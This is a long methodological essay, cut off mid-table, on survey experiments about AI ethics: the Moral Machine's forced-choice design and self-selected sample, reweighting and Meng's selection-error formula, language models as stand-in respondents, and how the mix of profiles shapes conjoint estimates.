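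However, the site set each slider's starting position to an estimate of the user's preference, based on the choices she had just made. Someone who had mostly spared the young found the age slider already on their side, and moving it to the center meant contradicting her earlier answers. Paulo and colleagues suggest that a wish to be consistent may have discouraged people from moving the sliders. They note that many users did move the age slider toward the middle, but not far enough to remove the preference. Awad and colleagues found the same pattern when they looked only at users who had moved the slider in question, but that group includes anyone who moved it only slightly.

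This makes the sliders much better evidence about status than about age. The starting positions pulled users toward their earlier choices, but on status they moved to the middle anyway. On age they stayed on the side where the site had placed them, which could mean either that they wanted cars to save the young or that they didn't want to revise their answers. Starting the sliders in the middle, or at random positions, would have separated the two explanations.

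### What a car that treats people equally would do

"Treat equally" does not specify what a car with failed brakes should do. It could mean tossing a coin, or staying on course no matter who is in the way. Paulo and colleagues observe that if it meant a coin toss, the car would kill the larger group in about half of the crashes where it must hit either a larger or a smaller group. Only 0.3% of respondents in Bigman and Gray's first study wanted to save fewer people, so Paulo and colleagues suspected that support for equality might shrink once respondents understood this.

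Later evidence on that point is less clear than they expected. Matros, Bilen and Matros (2026) ran three experiments on crashes in which a car can save either one life or many. They found robust support for a rule that gives passengers and pedestrians the same chance of survival, even when participants could also choose other probabilistic rules. Some people apparently want equal chances even when more people are likely to die as a result.

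Paulo, Kirchmair and Bigman (2025), in *Impartiality Preferences in Sacrificial Moral Dilemmas Involving Autonomous Vehicles*, replaced the vague third answer with specific rules. They argue that people want impartiality, meaning that the victims' personal characteristics should not influence the decision. Impartiality only rules out certain reasons, so a programmer needs a further rule to determine what the car does. For example, a car that always stays on course is impartial, even though the person in its path has no chance of being spared.

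The 102 respondents each considered three dilemmas: a child or an elderly person, a doctor or a homeless person, and a man or a woman. Besides choosing one of the two people, respondents could give a third, impartial answer. Depending on the version of the dilemma, this was to do nothing, to choose at random or to alternate between the two kinds of victim. Respondents chose the impartial answer 76% of the time when it meant doing nothing, 67% when it meant choosing at random and 61% when it meant alternating.

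Doing nothing was popular in the later study, even though staying on course had the smallest effect of all nine factors in the Moral Machine. The two results are compatible. When visitors to the Moral Machine site could save a child by swerving, few objected to swerving strongly enough to let the child die. In the later study, doing nothing also let respondents avoid choosing between two people, and many seem to have valued it for that reason.

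The three studies with a third answer agree much better about gender than about age.

| Third answer | Gender | Age |
|---|---|---|
| "Treat equally" (2020, first study) | 97.9% | 77.3% |
| Decide without considering the feature (2020, second study) | 92.6% | 61.1% |
| A specific impartial rule (2025) | 89.5% | 41.2% |

Almost everyone wants cars to ignore gender, however the question is worded. On age, support for impartiality falls from a large majority to a minority as the third answer becomes more explicit. In the 2025 study, 58.8% of answers favored saving the child, but with only 102 respondents, the margin of error is nearly 10 points either way. The studies also differ in their samples as well as their wording. They give no firm basis for claiming that the public wants cars either to ignore age or to save the young.

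Other researchers have begun to include a third option routinely. *Socially fluent AI decouples conversational signals from source identity in online interaction* (2026), a study of people working with AI teammates, uses a crash dilemma with three options (swerve, stay or choose at random) to avoid an artificial choice between two. *When Machines Join the Moral Circle* (2025), which also studies how groups reason with an AI teammate, offers a rule that treats all lives equally and describes including such an option as current best practice. However, it equates equal treatment with randomization, and most respondents who want equal treatment may mean something else.

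### What a forced choice leaves out

Suppose a car could save the young, save the old or ignore age. One person likes saving the young best, then ignoring age, then saving the old. Another would rather the car ignored age, but if it must favor one group, she wants it to save the young. In a forced choice between young and old, both choose to save the young. Their answers would match however many crashes they judged, because ignoring age is never an option.

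Bigman and Gray's first study suggests that the second kind of person is very common. In the group forced to choose, 96.1% saved the young, but in the group that could also choose equal treatment, only 22.2% did. Since the researchers assigned people to the groups at random, roughly 74% of respondents must have preferred to ignore age but would save the young over the old if forced to choose. For gender, the figure is about 86%.

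The same data also show that adding a third answer, equal treatment, did not change how people ranked the first two. On the age question, few respondents turned down equal treatment, but those who did favored the young over the old by about 98 to 2 (22.2% of the whole sample against 0.5%). In the forced-choice group the ratio was 96 to 4. On the number of victims, the two groups' ratios were almost identical. The forced choice therefore measured that ranking well, and in a conjoint experiment like the Moral Machine it can also measure how much weight people give to one feature against another.

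How useful such weights are depends on whether the car can ignore the feature. It must either swerve or stay on course, and if one group is larger, it will save either more people or fewer. For these features, it is reasonable to make people choose and to compare the effects, so the Moral Machine's results are informative. Visitors cared far more about the number of lives than about whether the car had to swerve, and most people still wanted to save more lives when they had a clearly worded alternative. But a car can ignore gender, fitness and status, and may not even be able to detect them. A forced choice does not let respondents say whether the car should use them at all.

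Bigman and Gray illustrate this with race, which the Moral Machine never included. If the site had made visitors choose between Black and white pedestrians, the analysis would have produced an AMCE for race, possibly a sizable one. Nobody would conclude from it that the public wants cars to discriminate by race. Yet the analysis would have calculated it exactly as it did for status, and the output would not have shown whether it reflected a preference that people endorse or a bias that they would disown.

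Offering a third answer also has drawbacks. Respondents can use it to avoid a painful decision or to give the answer that sounds fairest, and the results on age show how much its wording matters. A researcher who wants to know how an AI system should treat people could first ask, in several wordings, which features the system should consider. Forced choices would then be suitable for measuring how people weigh the features they want it to use.

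## The Moral Machine's volunteers: what a self-selected sample can show

The Moral Machine showed randomly selected crashes to people who chose to visit its site. The randomization let the researchers estimate how the age or status of the people in a crash changed visitors' choices. It does not show how those features would change the choices of people who never visited, a group that includes nearly everyone a self-driving car might hit. To estimate these effects for the public, researchers need either a random sample of the public or assumptions about how visitors differ from other people.

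Suppose a feature has an AMCE of 0.30 among technology enthusiasts and 0.10 among everyone else. Enthusiasts are 20% of the public, but a website about self-driving cars attracts them, so they are 70% of its visitors. The AMCE among visitors is then 0.7 × 0.30 + 0.3 × 0.10 = 0.24, while the AMCE for the public is 0.2 × 0.30 + 0.8 × 0.10 = 0.14. The visitors' AMCE is correct for them but 10 percentage points too high for the public, and adding another million visitors with the same mix of enthusiasts and others would not reduce that error.

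### Who took part

Four months after the launch, the site began offering visitors an optional survey about themselves, and 492,921 of them gave their details. Awad and colleagues report that about 70% were men, and that most had been to college and were in their twenties or thirties. The effects among these respondents were close to those in the full data, which is mildly reassuring, because visitors keen enough to take the survey might have had different preferences. But the comparison includes only people who came to the site, so it cannot show whether people who never visited have different preferences.

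Visitors also chose how many decisions to make. The 2.3 million visitors made about 17 each on average, and a session had 13. Someone who played ten sessions counted ten times as much as someone who played one. After their first session, visitors could see how their preferences compared with other people's, which may have changed their later answers. When Awad and colleagues repeated the analysis with only each visitor's first complete session, the direction and order of the effects stayed the same.

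Some countries, including the United States, Russia, Canada, Germany and France, supplied far more visitors than others. A worldwide average therefore depends on the target population, meaning the people it is supposed to describe. Researchers could keep the mix of countries found among the visitors, count every country equally (so that Luxembourg matters as much as China), or weight countries by population. Awad and colleagues consider all three options defensible but open to criticism.

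Awad and colleagues kept the mix of visitors as it was and treated them as representing a narrower population: internet users interested in driverless cars, who are likely to be the first to buy them. The visitors were not a random sample of that population either, and Awad and colleagues concede that it is hard to check whether women make up only 28% of it. That population is also an odd one to consult about whom a car should kill, since many pedestrians have no interest in driverless cars.

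### Weighting the visitors to match the public

Post-stratification is the usual remedy for an unbalanced sample. Researchers divide respondents into cells by traits such as age and sex, then give more weight to people in cells that the sample underrepresents. Awad and colleagues did this for American visitors, using 300 cells defined by six age groups, two sexes, five income levels and five levels of education. Their visitors fell into 280 of these cells. The other 20 held less than 4% of the people in the American Community Survey, the government survey that supplied the population figures. They weighted each visitor by the cell's share of the population divided by its share of the sample.

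The weights barely changed the size of the five strongest effects and left their order the same. Only the small preference for pedestrians over passengers changed noticeably. This would be good evidence that the visitors resembled the public if the four traits captured whatever made people visit. Otherwise, most of the error could remain after weighting.

Suppose that 30% of men and 10% of women are enthusiasts, and that enthusiasts of either sex are about nine times as likely as other people to visit the site. Two-thirds of the visitors will then be men, much as in the Moral Machine. A researcher can weight the visitors so that men and women count equally, but enthusiasts will still make up most of the weighted sample, because they are 80% of the male visitors and 51% of the female visitors.

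| Group | Share of enthusiasts | AMCE |
|---|---|---|
| Visitors | 70% | 0.24 |
| Visitors, weighted by sex | 65% | 0.23 |
| The public | 20% | 0.14 |

The weighting removes about a tenth of the error. It would remove all the error if enthusiasts were no more likely to visit than other people of the same sex. The researcher sees only the first two rows and might conclude that the sample was sound because weighting hardly changed the result.

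Awad and colleagues' weights assume that visitors in a cell are like the people in it who stayed away, which they call a strong assumption. They also found that age, gender, education, income, politics and religion had little influence on visitors' choices. Older and younger visitors, for example, leaned the same way on all nine factors, as did men and women. An imbalance in these traits is therefore less likely to have distorted the results, but this also means that weighting by them could not have changed the results much.

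Interest in technology is a more plausible source of error. The site's survey included four questions about attitudes toward machine intelligence, but Awad and colleagues did not use the answers in the paper. Researchers could weight by such answers if they asked a random sample of the public the same questions.

### Differences between countries

Awad and colleagues also argue that differences between countries support the validity of their results, even though the visitors selected themselves. They estimated the nine effects separately for 130 countries with at least 100 respondents each, then compared them with other researchers' data. Countries culturally closer to the United States, according to the World Values Survey, also had Moral Machine preferences closer to American ones (a correlation of 0.49 across 72 countries). Visitors from countries with more economic inequality favored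 high-status characters more strongly (a correlation of 0.41 across 98 countries).

People clicking at random would not have produced these patterns, and visitors evidently shared something of their country's culture. But the correlations would be the same if enthusiasts had inflated an effect by 10 points in every country, so they cannot show whether the effects are the right size.

Selection can also create differences between countries' estimates. Suppose the public's AMCE is 0.14 in both a rich country and a poor one. In the rich country, where most people are online, enthusiasts make up 50% of visitors, and in the poor country they make up 90%. The estimates are then 0.20 and 0.28, so the feature seems to matter more in the poor country although the two publics agree. Awad and colleagues found that their main correlations held up when they controlled for other traits of the countries,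 but those controls did not account for who within each country visited the site. The correlations are therefore better evidence for broad cultural differences than for any particular country's effect.

### How half a million volunteers can be worth 20 people

Meng (2018), in *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)*, worked out how far the average in a sample will be from the average in the population, however people came to be in it. Let $G$ be the effect of a feature on one person's choices, and let $R$ be 1 if she took part and 0 if she did not. The average effect among participants is $E(RG)/E(R)$, which differs from the population average $E(G)$ by

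$$\frac{\mathrm{Cov}(R,G)}{E(R)}.$$

The denominator is $f$, the share of the population that took part. The covariance is the correlation $\rho$ between taking part and the effect, multiplied by the standard deviations of both, which are $\sqrt{f(1-f)}$ for $R$ and $\sigma$ for $G$. Dividing by $f$ gives

$$\text{error} = \rho \times \sqrt{\frac{1-f}{f}} \times \sigma.$$

This algebra is exact and requires no assumptions about how people joined the sample. It covers only errors in who takes part, so it would not show whether people misread the pictures or disliked both options.

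Suppose 500,000 people volunteer from a population of 250 million adults, roughly the situation of the largest national group in the Moral Machine (448,125 respondents). Then $f$ is 0.002 and the square root is about 22, so a correlation of only 0.01 produces an error of about 0.22 standard deviations of the individual effects. A random sample of 20 people would typically be off by the same amount if researchers knew each person's effect exactly.

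Even a correlation of 0.01 can reflect substantial selection. In the example with enthusiasts, 0.7% of enthusiasts and 0.075% of other people would take part, a ninefold difference, but the correlation is only 0.056 because nearly everyone in both groups stays away. The standard deviation of the individual effects is 0.08, and multiplying the three terms gives the same error of 0.10 as before. If the correlation were 0.01, enthusiasts would be about 1.6 times as likely as others to take part, and would make up 29% of the sample, compared with 20% of the population.

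The figure of 20 people is somewhat unfair to the volunteers, because no survey can measure each person's effect exactly. In this example, an error of 0.22 standard deviations is 1.8 percentage points. If each person judged two relevant crashes, as in a Moral Machine session, a random sample would need about 1,500 people to be that accurate, since two choices reveal little about one person. Half a million volunteers would therefore give an estimate about as accurate as one from an ordinary national survey.

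The volunteers' answers would be a less accurate guide to public values if people differed more. Suppose 49% of people always spared the young and everyone else ignored age. This would give the Moral Machine's AMCE of 0.49, but the standard deviation would be 0.5, and the same correlation of 0.01 would produce an error of 11 points. If a feature affected everyone equally, the standard deviation would be zero and it would not matter who took part.

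Ordinary margins of error do not include the error from selection. The standard error for age in the Moral Machine is 0.0008, which gives a 95% interval of less than 0.2 percentage points either way. That interval describes how much the estimate might vary with more visitors of the same kind. It shrinks as the sample grows, but the error from selection remains. Meng warns that more data can therefore make us more confident in a wrong estimate.

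His main example is the 2016 US presidential election. He imagines pooling the polls into a single sample of about 2.3 million people, or 1% of eligible voters. Using a large election survey, he estimated a correlation of about −0.005 between supporting Donald Trump and reporting it to pollsters. Even that small a correlation would make the pooled sample no more accurate than a random sample of about 400, with a margin of error of about 5 points instead of the 0.06 expected from a random sample of 2.3 million.

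Meng could estimate this correlation because officials later counted the votes. Nobody knows how the whole public would answer the Moral Machine, and researchers cannot estimate the correlation from the sample alone, because everyone in it took part. Weighting the answers does not avoid the problem. Meng shows that the error of a weighted average follows a similar formula, in which unequal weights add to the error, so weighting helps only if it reduces the correlation enough to compensate.

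### How well convenience samples do in practice

The Moral Machine's visitors were volunteers attracted by its subject, and other samples raise the problem to different degrees.

| Sample | How people join |
|---|---|
| Volunteers | They come across the study and decide to take part |
| Opt-in panel with quotas | They sign up for online surveys, and the researchers admit set numbers by traits such as age and sex |
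| Probability sample | Researchers draw them at random, for example from a list of addresses |

Quotas work like weights applied in advance, so they depend on the same assumption that panel members are like other people of their age and sex. The later seven-country experiment on AI regulation used quota samples. But people usually join a panel before they know what a survey is about, so interest in AI should distort a panel sample less than it distorts a sample of visitors to a website about self-driving cars. Probability samples don't need this assumption at the start, but when many of the people selected refuse to answer, they depend on a similar assumption about those who do.

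In many survey experiments, the type of sample has made little difference. *Generalizability of heterogeneous treatment effect estimates across samples* (Coppock, Leeper and Mullinix, 2018) compared 27 experiments on national samples with repetitions on Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay, using 101,745 responses in all. Most of the national samples came from a panel recruited at random. Earlier work had found that the average effects in these pairs agreed well, and the researchers wanted to know why.

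Coppock and colleagues compared the effects within 16 subgroups, such as women, Republicans and people over 60. The two samples differed significantly in 59 of 393 comparisons (15%). Chance alone would produce about 5%, so some of the differences were probably real. But the two samples never showed significant effects in opposite directions. Within each experiment, most subgroups responded about equally, which in Meng's terms means the standard deviation was small. They concluded that this was the main reason the samples agreed.

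This is less clear for conjoint experiments, which the comparison left out. Most of the 27 experiments tested whether a stimulus, such as a message, changed people's attitudes. Someone who favors immigration and someone who opposes it may both shift slightly in the same direction after reading the same article, so the article has a similar effect on them despite their opposing opinions. A conjoint experiment on immigrants would measure the opinions themselves, which would differ a great deal. The Mechanical Turk workers had also come to earn money, while many of the Moral Machine's visitors presumably came because they were interested in self-driving cars.

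The direction of the Moral Machine's main results probably holds for the American and British public, because Bigman and Gray's forced-choice group, which roughly matched those populations, leaned the same way. We have much less reason to trust the exact sizes of the effects, because a gap of a few points between two effects, or between two countries, could easily come from who visited the site.

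### Language models in place of respondents

When a survey's respondents don't represent the population, a researcher might ask a language model to answer as the people who are missing. *Multi-dimensional Bias in Modeling Multi-dimensional Preferences* tests this idea on six published conjoint studies with 13 experimental set-ups. The researchers gave five language models each human respondent's demographic details and the same pairs of profiles, and asked the models to choose as that person would. The models included GPT-4o, two versions of Llama 3 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, all older or cheaper than the leading models of 2026.

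| What the researchers compared | Result |
|---|---|
| How often each level appeared among the chosen profiles | All models passed in all 13 set-ups |
| Which combinations of levels people chose | Models diverged from humans in 121 of 165 runs (73.3%) |
| Each individual's choices | No model passed |
| Direction of the AMCEs | Usually right |
| Size of the AMCEs | Typical error often above 0.05 |

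The test in the first row is very easy to pass. In the first section's example, assistants that refused made up 54% of the chosen profiles. A program that tossed a coin would choose them 50% of the time, and its distance from the human answers on the study's measure would be about 0.03, far below the limit of 0.3. But the test of individuals may be too strict, because Clayton and colleagues found that much of the variation in people's conjoint answers is noise, which no model could predict.

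The errors in size are more serious. An error of 0.05 is as large as the median AMCE in 15 highly cited conjoint experiments, so a model can get the direction right and still make a weak preference look strong. This happened with a study of climate agreements, where the models' estimates closely matched people's answers on which features were attractive but were far off on how much they mattered. The estimates also varied between models, often by more than the sampling error. The models may have been trained on the published results, so they could do worse on a new question. Stronger models might do better, but the researchers left out reasoning models because of their cost.

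*Can Large Language Models Represent Urban Publics?* (Cai, Hu and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar problem in a survey experiment on affordable housing that was not a conjoint. The researchers compared eight smaller, freely downloadable models with 843 people who had said how much they would support a project 2 miles from home and one an eighth of a mile away. On a four-point scale, proximity reduced people's support by 0.285 points more among homeowners than among renters. The closest model's difference was 0.242 points, and none of the other seven met the researchers' standard for closeness.

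Even that model was wrong about the groups behind the average. It understated the difference between owners and renters among Republicans and exaggerated it among independents. Within a typical group, its answers varied about a tenth as much as people's. When the question about the nearby project came first, the model's estimate shifted by 0.367 points, more than the entire human difference.

In both studies, the models were less reliable on differences between groups than on averages. Errors about those differences matter most for repairing a self-selected sample. To correct the Moral Machine's estimate for age, a researcher would have to know how much more or less age matters to its visitors than to people who would never visit such a site. The human answers in Cai and colleagues' study came from an online panel with demographic quotas, so even a model that matched them exactly could share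 the panel's selection error.

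## Profile realism: how the mix of profiles changes the estimate

Even with a representative sample, an AMCE depends on which profiles respondents see. It averages an attribute's effect over the other features, and the researcher decides how often each combination of those features appears. Most researchers make every combination equally likely, although real products and candidates are rarely distributed so evenly.

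Suppose a survey tests whether people prefer an AI assistant that acts without asking or one that asks for permission first. The two assistants in each pair do the same task, which is either low-stakes (booking a restaurant table) or high-stakes (moving someone's savings). Acting without asking makes respondents 10 percentage points more likely to choose an assistant for low-stakes tasks and 30 points less likely to choose it for high-stakes ones. If half the tasks in the survey are high-stakes, the AMCE is 0.5 × 10 − 0.5 × 30 = −10 points. If 95% of the tasks people give to assistants in real life are low-stakes, the average over those tasks is 0.95 × 10 − 0.05 × 30 = +8 points.

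The same answers therefore support opposite conclusions, depending on the share of high-stakes tasks. The average changes sign when that share is a quarter, so a researcher who reports only the average needs to know the real share fairly accurately.

### Uniform and population AMCEs

Brandon de la Cuesta, Naoki Egami and Kosuke Imai drew political scientists' attention to this problem in 2022. They distinguished the uniform AMCE, which gives every combination of the other features equal weight, from the population AMCE, which weights each combination by how common it is in the setting of interest. "Population" here refers to profiles, not respondents. They re-analyzed published candidate experiments and found that changing the weights could change the estimates substantially.

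Both quantities have the same form. Let $x$ be one combination of everything else in the task, including the rival profile's features. Let $\tau(x)$ be the attribute's effect in that combination and $w(x)$ the combination's share of the total. Then

$$\text{AMCE}_w = \sum_x w(x)\,\tau(x).$$

If $p(x)$ is a combination's real share and $u(x)$ its share in a uniform design, the population AMCE minus the uniform AMCE is

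$$\sum_x \left(p(x) - u(x)\right)\tau(x).$$

The difference is zero if the survey's mix matches the real one, or if the effect is the same in every combination. In the example, low-stakes tasks have 45 points more weight in reality than in the survey, and the effect is 40 points higher for those tasks, so the difference is 0.45 × 40 = 18 points.

The mix of profiles can change the estimate even when nobody's opinion of a feature depends on the other features. In the earlier example with five people, refusing questions about medicines had an AMCE of +12.5 points with an even mix, because the three who mildly preferred answers looked first at confidence and conversations. Now suppose that everyone's preferences stay the same, but 95% of assistants on the market say how sure they are and 95% delete conversations. In that case, 82% of randomly drawn pairs match on both features, up from 25%,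 so the three people decide by medicines much more often and the AMCE of refusing falls to −4.6 points.

### Matching the real mix

A researcher can match the real mix of profiles in the design, by having the software draw profiles at their real frequencies, or in the analysis, by reweighting effects estimated from a balanced design. The choice affects which effects the study estimates precisely. The table gives approximate 95% margins of error for the assistant example with 1,000 pairs, assuming all answers are independent.

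| Quantity | True value | Half the tasks high-stakes, reweighted afterwards | 5% of tasks high-stakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average over real tasks | +8 | ±5.8 | ±4.3 |
| Effect on low-stakes tasks | +10 | ±6.1 | ±4.4 |
| Effect on high-stakes tasks | −30 | ±5.0 | ±15.7 |

Drawing tasks at their real frequencies gives a better estimate of the average but a very imprecise estimate of the high-stakes effect, because only about 50 of the 1,000 pairs involve a high-stakes task. This is usually a bad trade for a study of AI behavior, since the rare cases are often the ones people worry about.

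Reweighting is harder with many attributes. The presidential candidate experiment in the first section showed respondents less than 2% of the possible candidates, so nobody could estimate a separate effect for each combination. Researchers instead have to use a statistical model that assumes, for example, that only pairs of attributes interact. They also need to know how often features occur together. If 5% of tasks are high-stakes and 20% of users are children, anywhere from 0% to 100% of the high-stakes tasks could come from children.

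For the assistant, the two separate effects are more useful than either average. An average would be the right guide only if the assistant had to behave the same way on every task. A developer can let it book the table but make it ask before it moves the savings, as these respondents prefer. Separate effects also stay useful when the mix of tasks changes. A bank, a travel company, or anyone who thinks the 95% is wrong could apply their own share of high-stakes tasks to the same two numbers.

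Frequency is also a poor measure of importance. High-stakes tasks get only 5% of the weight in the population AMCE, but they could account for most of the harm an assistant does. A developer who relied on a positive average would then choose a behavior that people reject in the tasks where mistakes harm them most.

Even after reweighting, the AMCE compares two levels of an attribute while giving both the same mix of other features. *Which Effect of Race?* (Leavitt 2026) argues that this is a choice, although discrimination researchers often treat it as a requirement of sound causal inference. Researchers can also use the same randomized data to estimate an effect in which each group's profiles have the other traits typical of that group. Leavitt re-analyzed an experiment on Spanish-language campaigning and found no detectable preference among Hispanic voters for Hispanic candidates when all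 other traits were held equal, but a clear preference when those traits could differ between the groups.

Both answers can be useful for AI. Suppose assistants that act without asking usually also keep conversations, because they need to learn what the user wants. A comparison of typical products would then include people's dislike of stored conversations, so it would better predict how the public will receive those products. But a developer who can build an assistant that acts without asking and deletes conversations needs the ordinary AMCE, because she is deciding about one behavior on its own.

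### Leaving out impossible combinations

Some researchers forbid combinations that make no sense, such as a doctor who never went to college. This also changes the mix of profiles, because some levels of an attribute can no longer appear with every combination of other features. The AMCE then covers only the combinations in which both levels being compared can appear.

Suppose the researcher decides that no company would sell an assistant that moves people's savings without asking, and forbids that combination. Acting and asking now compete only on low-stakes tasks, and the AMCE becomes +10 points. The researcher's assumption has removed the respondents' strongest opinion from the study. If she forgets to restrict the analysis to low-stakes tasks and subtracts one marginal mean from the other, she will get about 7 points, because both assistants ask in every high-stakes pair, which pulls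 the marginal mean for asking toward one half.

Rarity alone is therefore not a good enough reason to exclude a combination. A doctor without a degree is close to a contradiction, so respondents' opinions of one would be hard to interpret. An AI that moves money without permission is a bad product but a possible one, and a regulator might well want to know how much people object to it.

### Do odd profiles make people careless?

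Another reason to exclude odd combinations is that they might confuse respondents or make them stop taking the survey seriously. Bansak and Jenke (2025), in *Odd Profiles in Conjoint Experimental Designs*, tested this by tracking the eye movements of 147 people in 2022. Each person made 60 choices between two political candidates and 60 between two immigrants, in blocks of 15. For both candidates and immigrants, one block contained no odd combinations. A second contained unusual ones, such as a woman who works in construction, and a third contained implausible ones, such as a medical doctor with only an undergraduate education. The fourth mixed unusual and implausible combinations, and at least 72% of its profiles contained one or more of them.

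The odd combinations had very little effect. People looked at about as many features, about as often, in all four blocks. Within blocks, Bansak and Jenke ran 36 tests of whether people's attention changed with the number of odd combinations in a profile. In every test, an increase of one standard deviation in that number changed attention by less than 0.04 standard deviations. The AMCEs were also similar for profiles with many odd combinations and those with few. Bansak and Jenke found no sign that people became less attentive as they saw more odd combinations, and concluded that worries about carelessness should not decide whether to exclude a combination.

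This is good evidence about confusion but weaker evidence about carelessness. The participants, about two-thirds of them students, sat in front of an eye tracker and received $20. Bansak and Jenke expected them to pay more attention than usual, which would make them more likely to notice anything strange, but also less likely to give up on a silly question than someone rushing through an online survey at home.

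They suggest that the oddities mattered so little because people compare features one at a time rather than picturing a whole person. If so, an attribute's effect would depend less on the other features, which would help estimation. But it would also cast doubt on the survey as a model of real decisions. Someone who would never let an AI move her savings unasked might judge "acts without asking" and "moves savings" separately, and the survey would then understate her objection to the combination.

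### Attention and salience

A profile can also be unrealistic because of what it omits. *A Formal Theory of Survey Experiment Generalizability* (Fu and Li, 2024) argues that a survey changes both which features people consider and how much weight they give each one.

In their model, a person values an option by adding up its features, each multiplied by a weight, and the weights sum to one. A survey shows only some of the features that matter in real life, so the weights of those features increase proportionally until they sum to one. Suppose a person choosing a real assistant gives 10% of the weight to how it handles medicines and 60% to price, speed and other things the survey leaves out. The features in the survey then have 40% of the weight in real life but 100% in the survey. The weight on handling medicines rises from 10% to 25%, so its influence on her evaluation is 2.5 times too large.

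The second mechanism is salience, or how much a feature stands out. People give extra weight to features on which the two options differ sharply, so changing one feature can also change how much the others count. Fu and Li show that this can reverse the direction of an effect.

An earlier version of the paper tested these predictions. Across 67 experiments on political candidates, a candidate's gender had a smaller effect when the experiment included more attributes. The researchers then divided 1,200 Americans into five groups that saw 2, 4, 6, 8 or 10 attributes. In a second experiment, also with 1,200 people, they reduced salience by allowing only small differences between the two candidates, so a 52-year-old could face someone aged 40 or 60 but not 75.

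| Attributes shown | 2 | 4 | 6 | 8 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender effect, first experiment | 0.15 | 0.10 | 0.03 | −0.08 | −0.02 |
| Gender effect, small differences only | 0.45 | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.10 | 0.27 |

In the first experiment, the effect shrinks and changes sign as attributes are added, as the theory predicts. The second shows no reversal, which is also consistent with the theory. But the effect in the second experiment does not decline steadily, and it is larger with ten attributes than with four, six or eight. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that every additional attribute weakens the effects of the others.

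There is also a simpler explanation for the reversal in Fu and Li's first experiment. In the medicines example, adding attributes reversed the AMCE of refusing through arithmetic alone, with no change in anyone's attention. Adding attributes would produce both this arithmetic effect and a change in attention or salience, so the experiment cannot separate the two.

Other evidence suggests that people's choices depend less on the length of the table. *Using eye tracking to understand decision making in conjoint experiments* (2021) reports that choices stayed fairly stable as researchers added attributes and profiles, because people focused on the features that mattered to them. The 2021 study's 122 respondents looked at between 45% and 71% of the cells in a table with 11 attributes, according to *A Formal Test for Attribute Attendance in Conjoint Experiments* (2026).

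The two findings may concern different attributes. Fu and Li re-analyzed an experiment on hotel rooms that showed people between 4 and 22 attributes. The effects of the view and the internet connection kept the same direction however many attributes were shown, while the effects of the pillows and the closet changed direction repeatedly. Few of the estimates were statistically significant, so many of these changes could be chance variation around an effect near zero. A study of AI assistants can probably establish the direction of the effects for the attributes that matter most to people, but small effects may depend on which other attributes were in the table.

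### Crashes without uncertainty

The Moral Machine experiment assumed that, in every crash, cars could identify exactly who was in front of them and predict exactly who would die. Awad and colleagues acknowledge that both assumptions are technologically unrealistic and say they needed them to keep the project manageable. They add that cars will more often face situations where harm is possible but not inevitable, and will then have to divide the risk among the people on the road.

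For example, a self-driving car passing a cyclist has to decide how much room to leave. Moving away from her makes her safer but brings the car closer to the truck in the next lane. The car makes decisions like this all day, and each one shifts a small risk of injury from one person to another. Reweighting can make rare combinations in the data count for more, but none of the Moral Machine's crashes involved a small risk, so reweighting them can't show how people want the car to make these decisions.

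Uncertainty about identity causes a similar problem. Suppose the car's cameras indicate a 70% chance that the person on the left is a child and a 30% chance that the person on the right is. Sparing the person on the left instead of the person on the right then raises the chance of saving a child by 40 percentage points, compared with 100 in the Moral Machine. If people's preferences were proportional to probability, age would count 40% as much. But many people may not want a car to use a guess about someone's age at all, and an experiment cannot test this if its scenarios present everyone's age as certain.

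Furey and Hill (2020), in *MIT's moral machine project is a psychological roadblock to self-driving cars*, object that very few accidents resemble the Moral Machine's dilemmas. They argue that human error causes most accidents, so self-driving cars would save far more lives than they would lose by choosing wrongly in a rare dilemma. In their view, publicity about dilemmas could lead to more deaths by discouraging people from using the cars. They also think the site showed only cases that make saving the most lives look right. In one of their counterexamples, a car must hit either a vehicle whose passenger wears a seat belt or one whose passenger doesn't. Hitting the passenger with the seat belt is less likely to kill someone, but it would punish that person for being careful.

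The point about frequency is sound, but the other one overlooks that the Moral Machine varied whether pedestrians were crossing legally. Visitors gave this considerable weight. Awad and colleagues also responded to the point about frequency, arguing that people need to agree in advance on how a car should resolve dilemmas, however rare they are. That justifies asking about dilemmas, but not applying the answers to ordinary driving, where a car is trading small risks and seldom knows much about the people involved.

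### When there is no real mix to match

Researchers can look up the real distribution of candidates for Congress, but not of future AI systems. Any mix taken from today's assistants could be out of date by the time a study appears. Unrealistic profiles let researchers test whether people would accept a combination of features that nobody has built, which may be the combination a developer is most interested in. They also make it easier to separate the effects of features that tend to appear together in existing products.

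This is a good argument for showing people unrealistic profiles, but not for reporting a uniform average over them. That average depends on how the researcher happened to write the list of levels. If she replaces "low-stakes task" with three examples (booking a table, ordering groceries and sorting email) and keeps one high-stakes example, 75% of the tasks are low-stakes and the AMCE of acting without asking rises from −10 points to zero.

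A study should therefore state how often each level appeared, which combinations the researchers excluded and why, and which real or imagined systems the average is meant to describe. If it uses real frequencies, it should give their source and date, since usage changes quickly. Researchers should also name in advance the features most likely to change an effect, such as the stakes of a task, and report the effect separately at each level of those features. If they also give a single average, they can state the mix at which it would change sign. For the assistant that acts without asking, the sign changes when one task in four is high-stakes. A reader who knows how people use such assistants can judge whether the actual share is above or below that.

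## The seven-country experiment on AI regulation

In December 2025, the political scientists Magnus Lundgren and Jonas Tallberg asked 14,239 people in seven countries to choose between proposals for regulating AI. On average, respondents preferred proposals meant to protect people's safety to those meant to promote innovation. The evidence for this average preference is strong, but it does not show how many people put safety first. Their paper, *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, concludes that AI governance is "systematically misaligned with citizen demand." That conclusion fits the United States much better than China.

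### Three choices about regulation

Lundgren and Tallberg recruited about 2,000 adults in each country from opt-in panels, with quotas for age, gender and education. Each respondent judged nine pairs of proposals, three each on AI in the workplace, in policing and in warfare. A short text before each set described both benefits and risks. The proposals varied on three attributes, each with two levels.

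| Attribute | One level | The other level |
|---|---|---|
| What the regulation would strengthen | People's safety against AI harms | Technological innovation in AI |
| Who would develop it | Government authorities | Technology firms |
| Where it would apply | National level | International level |

Respondents picked one proposal from each pair and rated both from 1 (strongly oppose) to 7 (strongly support). No proposal pursued safety and innovation together, so anyone who wanted both had to choose between them.

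Across all seven countries, respondents were 12.5 percentage points more likely to choose a proposal if it aimed at safety. The other two effects, for government authority and international rules, were much smaller, at about 2.9 points each. The table gives the AMCEs in percentage points, and an asterisk marks effects that are not statistically significant at the 5% level.

| Country | Safety over innovation | Government over firms | International over national |
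|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | +22.2 | +5.2 | +3.4 |
| Germany | +21.0 | +5.7 | +4.2 |
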